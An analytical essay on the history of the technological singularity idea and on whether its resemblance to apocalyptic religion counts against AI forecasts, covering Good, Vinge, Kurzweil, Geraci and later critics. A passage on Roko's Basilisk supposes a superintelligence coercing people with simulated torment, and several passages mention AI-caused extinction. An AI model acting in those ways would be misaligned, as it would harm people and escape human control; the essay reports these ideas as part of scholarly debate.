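# The technological singularity and the language of apocalypse: how the association affects public reasoning about AI

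## What people mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that ordinary expectations about human affairs no longer hold. Mathematicians, roboticists and inventors have made versions of this prediction since the 1950s. Some extrapolate from the history of computing, while others reason about what would happen once machines could design better machines. Popular versions also predict an end to ageing, human extinction, or intelligence filling the cosmos, and critics have often called the idea religion.

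That charge is hard to judge because people use the word "singularity" for several distinct claims, and they often assume that someone who rejects one rejects them all. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the Georgetown University government scholars Fisher and Severini (2025), cites a count of nine overlapping theories. An engineer can doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper at the old rate without taking a view on whether a machine could design its own successor. Likewise, a reader's distaste for talk of cosmic destiny is not a reason to doubt a forecast about chips.

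The idea of a singularity is no longer remote from what computers can do, as it was for most of its history. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, so they already help design their successors.

Fisher and Severini define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a deliberately loose way, as AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of different tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In recursive self-improvement, one possible route from AGI to superintelligence, an AI system improves the design of AI systems, the improved system does the next round of design better or faster, and the process repeats. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research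 group Forethought separates improvements to software, chip technology and chip production, and expects AI to take over the software work first, where the delays are shortest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

Accounts of the idea usually start with the mathematician John von Neumann, though the evidence is slender. His friend Stan Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam summarises the conversation in his own words, without recording which of the two men used the term or mentioning intelligent machines. In the preceding sentence, he reports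 von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, presented the remark as von Neumann's own words and took it to mean that progress is exponential, which goes beyond what Ulam wrote.

Acceleration was not a new theme either. Fisher and Severini point to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later extended it to thought.

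The claim about machines has a separate origin. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He reasoned that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

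His better-known paper of 1965 tightened the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a now-famous sentence, he concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", with the proviso that it had to be "docile enough" to explain how people could control it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) includes the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In Kurzweil's epigraph and organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, the sentence ends with a full stop before the proviso.

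Vinge gave the word its present use. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. In the same passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its *Singularity* entry, he complained that writers who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

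Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". AI is one possible route to it, but computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. Any of these would count because Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, whereas he noted that von Neumann seemed to have had "normal progress" in mind. He thought the event was inevitable if it was possible, since governments and companies would compete to get there first, and he expected it by 2030. He was much less certain about what would follow, and the essay considers both physical extinction and immortality.

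The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar idea without using the word "singularity". In *Mind Children* (1988), which organism.earth excerpts, he foresaw machines taking over human culture, "including their own construction and increasingly rapid self-improvement, without us". He based his forecasts on a comparison of the power of computers and nervous systems. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) described generations of robots with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, each matched to the computing power of the animal's brain. He wrote cheerfully in *Mind Children* that humanity would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In the later book, as Kurzweil quotes it, he called the robots our "evolutionary heirs".

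Kurzweil's definition is the broadest. He describes the singularity as a future period, which he dated to 2045, when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid, its impact so deep" that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. A single technology grows fast and then levels off, but a new one takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He estimates that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate, the total is 20,460 years. (If the rate climbs smoothly, it is nearer 15,000.) The estimate depends on the doubling, which is much harder to establish than the arithmetic. Kurzweil plots fifteen lists of milestones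 in biological and technological history and finds the gaps between events shrinking steadily towards the present. He takes the agreement among the lists as proof that the pattern does not depend on his own selection. But nearly all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date, and would share any tendency to find recent events more important than remote ones.

Kurzweil concedes that none of this yields a singularity in the mathematician's sense. He claims only that growth will become too fast for an unaided human being to follow. He illustrates the mathematical sense with *y* = 1/*x*, which grows past every limit as *x* approaches zero. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, grows exponentially and stays finite at every date. The position of the "knee of the curve", which Kurzweil believes we are now reaching, depends on the graph's vertical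 scale. To reach infinity on a particular day, a quantity must grow faster than in proportion to its size. For example, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² has the solution *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which becomes infinite at time *T*.

### Three schools and their quarrels

Versions of the singularity idea had diverged enough that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

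Members of the accelerating-change school, such as Kurzweil, hold that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Their strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything in our experience. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable to us, just as one would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

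Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers only 0.9 more on average, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to ten improvements before the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1 more, the series has no finite sum and growth continues until physical limits stop it. Good's 1965 argument shows how the loop could start, but it doesn't establish how many further improvements each one would trigger.

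Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims mostly do not. Extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because it assumes that progress will keep to its old curve once machines are doing the research. Good treats the arrival of machines that redesign themselves as a break from the earlier trend. Kurzweil also takes account of such machines, but he expects them to keep the trend going after human researchers have become too slow to sustain it, which he calls "exactly what is predicted" by his formula.

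Kurzweil disagrees with Vinge about whether anyone can describe life after the singularity. He compares the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole past which nobody outside can see, but he still describes what lies beyond it in detail, including microscopic robots in the bloodstream, bodies that people change at will in virtual reality, and machines that satisfy our wishes with a trivial part of their powers. On the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defends this by noting that physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one. The comparison is weaker than he supposes, because physicists reason from equations they have tested elsewhere, while nobody has a tested theory of what a mind far beyond ours would want.

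The strong event-horizon claim goes too far. An opponent who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat him, because he knows its goal is to win. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online debate about Vinge's essay, one contributor argued that we might foresee some simple facts about posthuman behaviour, much as ants can predict a little of ours. Vinge was inconsistent on this point. He told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, excerpted by Elon University, that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", but his essay had already offered "best guesses" about minds that copy themselves, merge and communicate far faster than speech allows.

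Yudkowsky complained of writers who mash the different schools of thought about the singularity into "Singularity paste". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, also merges them. It introduces Good's intelligence explosion and adds that later authors called it the technological singularity, citing Vinge and Kurzweil, although by Yudkowsky's own classification those two meant something else by the term.

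### Growth, outcome and meaning

The three schools differ mainly over how change will happen and how much of it anyone can foresee. A different division, which applies to all three, is more useful for the comparison with religion. A *growth claim* is about how fast AI capability will rise and why. An *outcome claim* is about what follows for humanity, such as abundance, immortality or extinction. A *meaning claim* is that the change is the destiny or purpose of history. Fisher and Severini draw part of this distinction when they observe that the question of whether AGI will transform society comes before the question of whether it will help or harm.

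Good's 1959 lecture makes a growth claim and an outcome claim. The growth claim is that a machine will design a better machine and an explosion will result. Good leaves the outcome open. He thinks the machines' handling of the problem will decide whether the result is "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", and that what matters most is to make serving people their aim. The passage makes no meaning claim. (The 1965 paper comes near to one in an aside, where Good suggests that "metaphysically" the function of evolution might be the attainment of understanding, but the explosion argument does not use it.) When people leave out his proviso about docility, they keep the growth claim but present a conditional outcome as a promised one.

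Kurzweil runs the three together within a few lines. He makes a growth claim with an end point when he writes that accelerating returns will continue until machine intelligence has come close to "saturating" the matter and energy in our vicinity. He then makes an outcome claim, that intelligence will spread outward until it fills the entire universe. He adds: "This is the destiny of the universe." That last sentence adds no prediction, and no measurement of computing power could support or refute it, but it does the most to make the passage sound like scripture. Fisher and Severini trace the same strain to the words "meaning and purpose" on the first page of the chapter, but Kurzweil is only describing there what he had been looking for, so the lines about destiny are better evidence. He is more careful about outcomes, warning that the singularity will also amplify our destructive inclinations,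 so "its full story has not yet been written".

Yudkowsky listed one further meaning of the word, which he dreaded and called "Apocalyptism". It is the impression someone gets from a blog post about a newspaper article, that a bunch of crazy nerds believe "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen" and that it's "geek religion, man". This meaning still includes an outcome but doesn't specify it, so the listener supplies the meaning. It leaves out the claim about growth, which is the part that evidence about computers could most directly support or undermine.

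## What makes a forecast apocalyptic

People who call the singularity "geek religion" often mean only that it sounds like the end of the world. Scholars of religion define "apocalyptic" and "millenarian" more exactly, and readers can use their definitions to check which parts of a forecast fit.

The Greek word *apokalypsis* means revelation or unveiling, and is the first word of the Book of Revelation. *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary article from CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, quotes the book's opening, in which God makes known through an angel "what must soon take place". J. J. Collins's 1979 definition, reproduced by Catholic Resources, describes an apocalypse as a narrative in which an otherworldly being reveals to a human both a coming salvation and a supernatural world. His definition does not require a catastrophe. Domenico Agostini, who studies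 ancient apocalyptic literature, told the news agency AP (2025) that "in the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative". Such texts encouraged people facing hardship or persecution. The word's darker sense comes from the visions of destruction in the Book of Revelation.

Rowland (2017), in *Definitions of "Apocalypse, Millennialism / Millenarianism and Messianism"*, holds that apocalyptic understanding comes by revelation and not by analysis. Hardly any writer on the singularity is apocalyptic in this sense. Kurzweil plots milestones on a graph and Good argues from a definition. A sceptic can check the graph or dispute the definition, but could not do the same with what the angel reveals to John in the Book of Revelation.

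Other definitions are based on what people expect to happen. The theological encyclopaedia SAET describes apocalypticism as a belief that history is determined, that the present age faces an imminent crisis, and that good will triumph over evil. Millenarianism adds the expectation of a period of peace on earth before the final judgment. It is named after Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation.

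The historian Norman Cohn, who studied revolutionary movements in the Middle Ages, gave the definition that later scholars have mostly worked from or argued with. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes it in full. Millenarians, in Cohn's account, expect a salvation with five marks:

- collective, because the faithful enjoy it together;
- earthly, because it happens in this world and not in heaven;
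- imminent, because it comes both soon and suddenly;
- total, because it makes life perfect and not merely better;
- miraculous, because supernatural powers bring it about or help to.

All five of Cohn's criteria describe a kind of salvation, so a prediction that everyone will die meets none of them as he wrote them.

Research on newer groups led scholars to loosen two of Cohn's criteria. Members of the Solar Temple, who committed group murders and suicides in the 1990s, had hoped for a New Age on earth. When it failed to arrive, they looked to another planet instead. Believers in UFOs often expect visitors who obey the laws of nature. *New Religious Movements* therefore allows a heavenly salvation as well as an earthly one, and replaces "supernatural" agencies with "superhuman" ones. A superintelligent machine would by definition be superhuman, though not supernatural, so a forecast of salvation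 by machine meets the revised criteria but not Cohn's.

The same article distinguishes catastrophic millennialism, in which violence destroys a corrupt order to make way for a new one, from progressive millennialism, in which people build the new order themselves in harmony with a divine or superhuman plan. Movements can shift between the two. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies as an optimistic New Age group, became more catastrophic in outlook after it met opposition. Kurzweil clearly belongs to the progressive type, as did the Protestants of the Social Gospel movement, who hoped to bring about God's kingdom through social reform. This range suggests that being a progressive millennialist is little evidence of whether someone is deluded or dangerous.

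### Geraci's comparison

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has argued since the 2000s that singularity writing belongs to this tradition. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he found that popular books about robots share three elements with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of humans so that they can live there in purified bodies.

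Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, details the parallels between ancient apocalyptic texts and the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men are alienated from bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die within a few decades. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Their new world is cyberspace, which people enter by "uploading", that is, copying the pattern of a mind from the brain into a computer, where it can live for ever as software. Both men also expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough. In their books evolution guarantees the outcome, as God does in the ancient texts. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a parallel in the order of events. Revelation has a thousand-year reign on earth and then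 a New Jerusalem, while the roboticists expect an earthly paradise of technology and then the end of biological life.

The match is close in both the story's structure and its vocabulary. Geraci also claims that these beliefs are "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", but his evidence for this causal claim is weaker.

Much of Geraci's evidence comes from a small number of popular books. He names four principal texts, two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, with support from a few other authors. Two of these don't fully agree about uploading. Kevin Warwick thinks people will add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy doesn't specify what will happen. Geraci writes that robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" the religious promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people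 told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. His survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books, but he recruited respondents through robots.net and similar channels, and those who had read the books did not necessarily believe them. He also treats a special report on the singularity in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as proof of the movement's growing significance, although most of the contributors thought a singularity remote or impossible. This evidence supports a conclusion about a genre of popular science, but very little about what AI researchers believe or why.

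Scholars who look for parallels will also usually find some. The ancient writers whom Geraci describes wanted God to defeat the evil that made good people suffer, while Moravec and Kurzweil complain of short memories and short lives. People who weren't raised on the Bible also want not to die. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds into robots by studying ancient Christianity, and he recognises the pattern only in hindsight.

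Geraci's comparison with Japan is a better test of his theory because the evidence could have contradicted it. If religious background shapes hopes for robots, a country with a different background should have different hopes. Geraci reports that Shinto priests performed rituals when Japanese factories received their first industrial robots, and that popular Japanese books treat robots as part of the sacred world rather than as a way to escape the body. This is what his theory predicts, but the evidence is a handful of anecdotes from one country, and he says the subject needs considerably more data.

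According to Geraci and Robinson, Syed Mustafa Ali argues that Geraci's analysis misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. This objection would extend the apocalyptic reading, whereas the others would limit it.

### Five cases

To make the definitions easier to judge, the table applies them to five varied forecasts. It uses Cohn's marks loosely, for any predicted change, good or bad, and has a separate column for the promise of salvation that Cohn required.

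| Case | Collective and earthly | Soon and sudden | Total | Cause | Promise of salvation | Geraci's elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Yes | Soon, but on a smooth curve | Yes | Superhuman | Yes | All three |
| Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines (1965) | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Superhuman | Only if the machine is docile | None |
| A bare estimate of a 10% risk of extinction | Yes | Depends on the period given | Yes, if it happens | Unstated | No | None |
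| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Yes | Sudden, but undated | Yes | Superhuman | No | None |
| Scientists' warnings of nuclear war | Yes | Sudden, but undated | Nearly | Human | No | None |

Kurzweil's book meets almost all of Cohn's marks. The exception is suddenness, since he expects the change to arrive along a curve that people can already plot. Without his line about the destiny of the universe, the book would still meet most of them, because the marks are about outcomes and it would still promise everyone a transformed life without ageing. It would lose the idea that history is directed toward this outcome. Each remaining prediction needs its own evidence, so a person can take the growth claim very seriously and still think the promise of immortality is wishful. Max Tegmark, a physicist who warns that unregulated AI is dangerous, told AP that the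 scientific case for theories like Kurzweil's is "in no way stronger than the case for a religious afterlife".

Good's paper is closer to a salvation story than its famous sentence suggests. He opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. But he expresses no disgust with the body and promises no life in cyberspace. Geraci and Robinson list him among the forerunners and credit Moravec and Kurzweil with giving the movement its direction. The other entries in his row would be the same without his aside about the purpose of evolution.

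A bare estimate of extinction risk contains no claim about meaning that could be removed. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent also thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding extinction, which is a long way from believing that history is determined. In one respect, though, the estimate is more like a revelation than Kurzweil's graphs are, because listeners who aren't given the reasoning have to trust the person who announces the number. Forecasters can fix this by publishing their reasoning, but not by softening their tone.

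Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, and that governments must therefore prevent it. This forecast is the most frightening of the five, and it resembles what scholars call avertive apocalypticism, in which a prophet announces a disaster that people can still avoid by changing their ways. *Why Study Millennialism Today?* describes an avertive millennialism in which a collective salvation for the elect follows once believers have averted the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such reward, only that people will go on living if governments listen. They too make no claim about the purpose of history, so their argument has to rest on their claims about machines and the people who build them.

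Warnings of nuclear war are the most useful comparison because they have both religious and scientific versions. Lockhart (2022) counts fear of a nuclear or asteroid cataclysm as apocalyptic thinking. In the late 1980s Elizabeth Clare Prophet, the leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, warned of nuclear war. *New Religious Movements* reports that her remedy was for followers to recite vigorous "decrees" calling on ascended masters for protection. Prophet and the physicists who warned of nuclear war feared the same missiles but differed over what would set them off and what would stop them. Only the physicists' account could be corrected by someone who knew about missiles. The physicists also used apocalyptic imagery, such as the clock approaching midnight that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947.

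All five cases are collective, earthly and nearly total, but so is any disaster large enough to threaten humanity, so these features can't distinguish a prophecy from an epidemiologist's forecast. The promise of salvation and the longing to leave the body do separate the cases, and only Kurzweil's book has both. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) uses "millenarianism" in what it calls a "looser sense" that covers beliefs in either a golden age or the destruction of humanity through technology. By that definition, Yudkowsky and Soares are as millenarian as Kurzweil, although they expect the opposite result and want the opposite policy.

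### Believers' words and critics' words

A religious word in a text about AI may come from the person making the forecast or from someone mocking it. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between religious language that develops among climate activists and terms that outsiders impose on them, such as "cult" or "prophet". The researchers also compared two ways of finding religious language in more than 880,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental organisations. A list of religious terms consistently flagged more sentences than AI language models did when asked to judge the text. Counting words is therefore a poor guide to who is being religious, since a sentence may mention a cross without expressing devotion.

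Some of the openly religious language about AI comes from people who work on it. In *Transcendent Man*, a 2009 documentary about him, Kurzweil is asked whether God exists and answers "Not yet". As Geraci notes, he had already described his work as a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. When AP asked him in 2025 whether AI was his religion, he eventually said "Yes", and explained that his thoughts about the future affect his attitude to being here and to what he does. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, went further and founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on AI.

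Such cases are unusual. Most transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology, regard their groups as philosophical or scientific. Geraci classifies these groups as religious anyway, using David Chidester's definition of religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is so broad that it would also cover much science fiction and perhaps a seminar on human evolution.

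The critics' favourite phrase for the singularity, "the Rapture for nerds", came out of science fiction. SF Encyclopedia quotes it from a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). In one strand of Protestant belief, the Rapture is the moment when Christ takes living believers up to heaven. The economist Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, a message to a mailing list of people with hopes for the singularity, remarked that "people like us are clearly the bad guys in the book". The phrase is mocking, but Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, pointed out that the nerds in the novel turn out to be right, because they get their Rapture and remain conscious afterwards.

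MacLeod's novel is an early use of "the Rapture of the nerds" in print, but he seems not to have invented the phrase. In an online conversation, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had got it from somewhere else, though Stross could not remember where. Ten years after the novel appeared, the joke had reached the engineering press. *singularity watch* (2008), an item in the religious magazine First Things, repeated with some pleasure *IEEE Spectrum*'s description of the singularity as "the Rapture for geeks". Stross and Cory Doctorow then used *The Rapture of the Nerds* as the title of a comic novel in 2012. In the same online conversation, Stross said he would find such an event "kind of cool" and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Novelists have used the phrase much more affectionately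 than people who later used it as a put-down.

Supporters of the singularity have often resented the comparison with religion. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) likens critics to someone who reasons that a car is a cheetah because both are fast. This is a fair point about labels, but the same essay predicts eternal life, free travel to any planet and free goods of every kind, and says that humans will "supersede God's hypothetical supernatural powers". A writer can sincerely reject the religious label and still make predictions that meet most of Cohn's criteria.

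Discrediting opponents by calling them millenarians is also an old practice. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) observes that liberals have used such language to present rival ideologies of both left and right as fanatical. The term usefully describes what people hope for, but those who apply it may have a stake in the argument.

### From popular books to AI companies

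The anthropologist Beth Singler studied believers in person and online, which partly answers the complaint that the evidence comes from books. She argues, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, that anxiety is at the root of both the hope and the fear in apocalyptic visions of AI. The hopeful example is a small transhumanist conference at a British university in 2016, where a speaker urged the audience to phase out suffering by redesigning human nature. When Singler suggested to the participants that their search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about a deity, they strongly denied it.

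Singler's example of despair is a thought experiment from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded for people interested in reasoning well. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, perhaps with endless torment in a simulation. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, which became known as Roko's Basilisk, and said that it had caused some readers psychological damage. A few members said they had met the same threat at Sunday school. The threat clearly resembles hell, but the episode is not very representative. In the forum's 2016 survey, about 84 per cent of those who answered the question had no religious views, and most arguments about AI risk do not involve a machine that punishes people for failing to help create it. Anxiety is also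 a weak sign of apocalyptic thinking, since people also worry about things that are plainly dangerous.

By 2025 the people using this language included the heads of the largest AI companies. Geraci told AP that "what was once very weird is kind of everywhere". He thinks the impressive technologies behind AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have put aside ordinary religion. He also sees a newer motive in money, which he says the fantasy was not really generating twenty years earlier. A list of religious terms would flag four of the men AP quotes, but they use those terms in quite different ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called his company's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky". Geoffrey Hinton calls AI "godlike" while warning of its dangers. The investor Peter Thiel, who argues that AI could help bring about the Antichrist, seriously wants to relate technology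 to the Bible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is mocking his rivals when he says they talk as if "they're creating God or something".

AP also includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines the defeat of most diseases and a renaissance of democracy within five to ten years. This vision resembles progressive millennialism in scale and timing. But Amodei describes what might happen "if everything goes right", and the passages AP quotes describe longer and freer human lives, not an escape from the body.

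Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) makes the most ambitious recent comparison. It divides millenarian stories into six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a divine or supernatural intervention, and a utopia. In the AI version, imperfect bodies are the soiled state, and technology is the prophesied way out. Mass unemployment is the tribulation, and misaligned superintelligence is the threat. The saviour is the researcher who solves alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right aims, and an age of abundance follows. Thelot also asks who will enter this paradise, and suspects it will be people who can afford the technology. That question is worth asking about any expensive invention, whether or not the six stages apply.

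The stages are too easy to match. Thelot's own example of a secular "intervention" is scientists finding a last-second way to divert an asteroid, so a successful diversion would fit much of the pattern. The fourth stage is called "existential risk", a term already used in the debate about AI, so it is unsurprising that the debate includes that stage. The full sequence also combines one group's hopes with another's fears. The imperfect body and the digital paradise come from Kurzweil and the catastrophe from Yudkowsky, but a person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no sixth stage. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", which would follow only if a resemblance to older prophecies were evidence against them.

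## Whether resemblance to religion counts against the claim

Critics who call the singularity a religion seldom explain why the resemblance makes the prediction less likely. They could mean that people believe in it for bad reasons, that beliefs of this kind have always proved false, or that its supporters lack adequate evidence. Each charge needs its own reply, and none is equally strong against a forecast about computing and a promise of eternal life.

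### The fear of death

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot connects belief in the singularity with the fear of death in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. She recalls Hume's remark that people acknowledge "invisible powers" because they are anxious about their future, and Freud's view that belief in an afterlife serves to "exorcise the terrors of nature". Psychologists who support terror management theory, a modern descendant of both ideas, hold that knowing about death could fill people with disabling terror, and that people protect themselves by believing in immortality and in powerful guardians. Proudfoot suggests that belief in the singularity is a newer way to ease the same fear, based on neuroscience and AI instead of revelation.

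A critic could build the following argument on this explanation:

1. People are afraid of death and want to escape it.
2. This wish would make people believe in a singularity whether or not the evidence favoured one.
3. If people would hold a belief whatever the evidence, the fact that they hold it is no reason to think it true.
4. So the fact that people believe in a singularity is no reason to expect one.

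This conclusion removes one reason for expecting a singularity but gives no reason to rule one out. Anyone who infers from it that the singularity will not happen commits the genetic fallacy, which is to reject a claim because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail. The reverie was a poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists later found better ones, and the molecule is a ring. Proudfoot avoids the fallacy by granting in a footnote that her account of the motive does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion.

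The origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for it is that someone else holds it. Suppose a surveyor tells a buyer that a house is sound, and the buyer then learns that the seller is paying the surveyor. The buyer has lost a reason to think the house is sound, but the payment isn't evidence that it is unsound. If the surveyor also handed over his measurements, the buyer can check them, and the payment hardly matters.

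Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is like the measurements, because his feelings about mortality have no bearing on whether designing machines is an intellectual activity at which a machine could surpass us. Kurzweil's timeline is more open to bias, because he had to judge which lists of milestones to use and how to read them, and a strong wish can influence such judgements without the person noticing. An estimate of the chance of extinction given without any reasoning is the most open to bias.

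The premise that the wish would produce the belief regardless of the evidence also needs more support than Proudfoot gives it. She cites a general theory of human motives but no measurements of how much singularity believers fear death. Psychologists could test the premise by reminding some people of their mortality and then asking everyone in the study how soon they expect superintelligence. Even a positive result would apply mainly to the belief Proudfoot discusses, that people will survive death as software. Fear of death is a very plausible explanation for that belief, but a less plausible one for an engineer's expectation that AI research will speed up. It is also hard to see what comfort Yudkowsky and Soares get from predicting that everyone will die.

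Other writers trace the belief to different sources. Geraci derives it from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, replying to Proudfoot in Eden and colleagues' collection, thinks it "obvious" that technological hopes of immortality are directly inspired by religious ones, and doubts that a psychological explanation is even needed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, traces today's fears of AI partly to nuclear war. It points to decades of films, from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Godzilla*, in which uncontrolled science endangers humanity. These histories can all be partly true, since they concern different people and different claims. But the nuclear history is a problem for critics who want to explain the fear away, because nuclear weapons really can destroy cities. People who learned to fear technology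 from a real danger may be wrong to fear AI, but the origin of their fear isn't evidence that they are.

Sceptics have motives as well. Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity who contributed a reply to the same collection, says that people who doubt machines can match us start from an intuition that humans are special and then look for arguments to defend it. He has no better evidence for this than Proudfoot has about believers. In 1950 Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, in which people reject thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful, and remarked that such people needed consolation more than refutation. If people's wishes are grounds for doubting a forecast, they are also grounds for doubting its denial, so deciding between the two still requires looking at the evidence about machines.

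### The record of earlier prophecies

The science writer Michael Shermer has a joke about singularity forecasts. As Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, puts it, "we are 10 years away … and always will be". The joke is about timing, and singularity writers have indeed missed dates of their own, but there is a broader inductive argument close behind it:

1. The singularity is one of a large class of beliefs that a new world is about to arrive.
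2. Every earlier belief in this class has turned out to be false.
3. Unless we know something special about a new case, we should give it about the success rate of its class.
4. So the chance of a singularity is close to zero.

Forecasters who take the outside view set aside the details of a case and ask how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. The method has a good record on ordinary plans. When the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked students for a date by which they were 99 per cent sure they would finish an academic project, fewer than half finished by then. A student would probably have made a more accurate prediction by ignoring his plan and checking how late his last few projects had been.

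In 2010 a LessWrong member writing as "taw" applied the method to the forum's own beliefs. Taw classed belief in the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and belief in superintelligence with beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings. By taw's count, no belief in either class had come true. Taw invited other members to find a convincing class that made a singularity probable, but doubted that they could.

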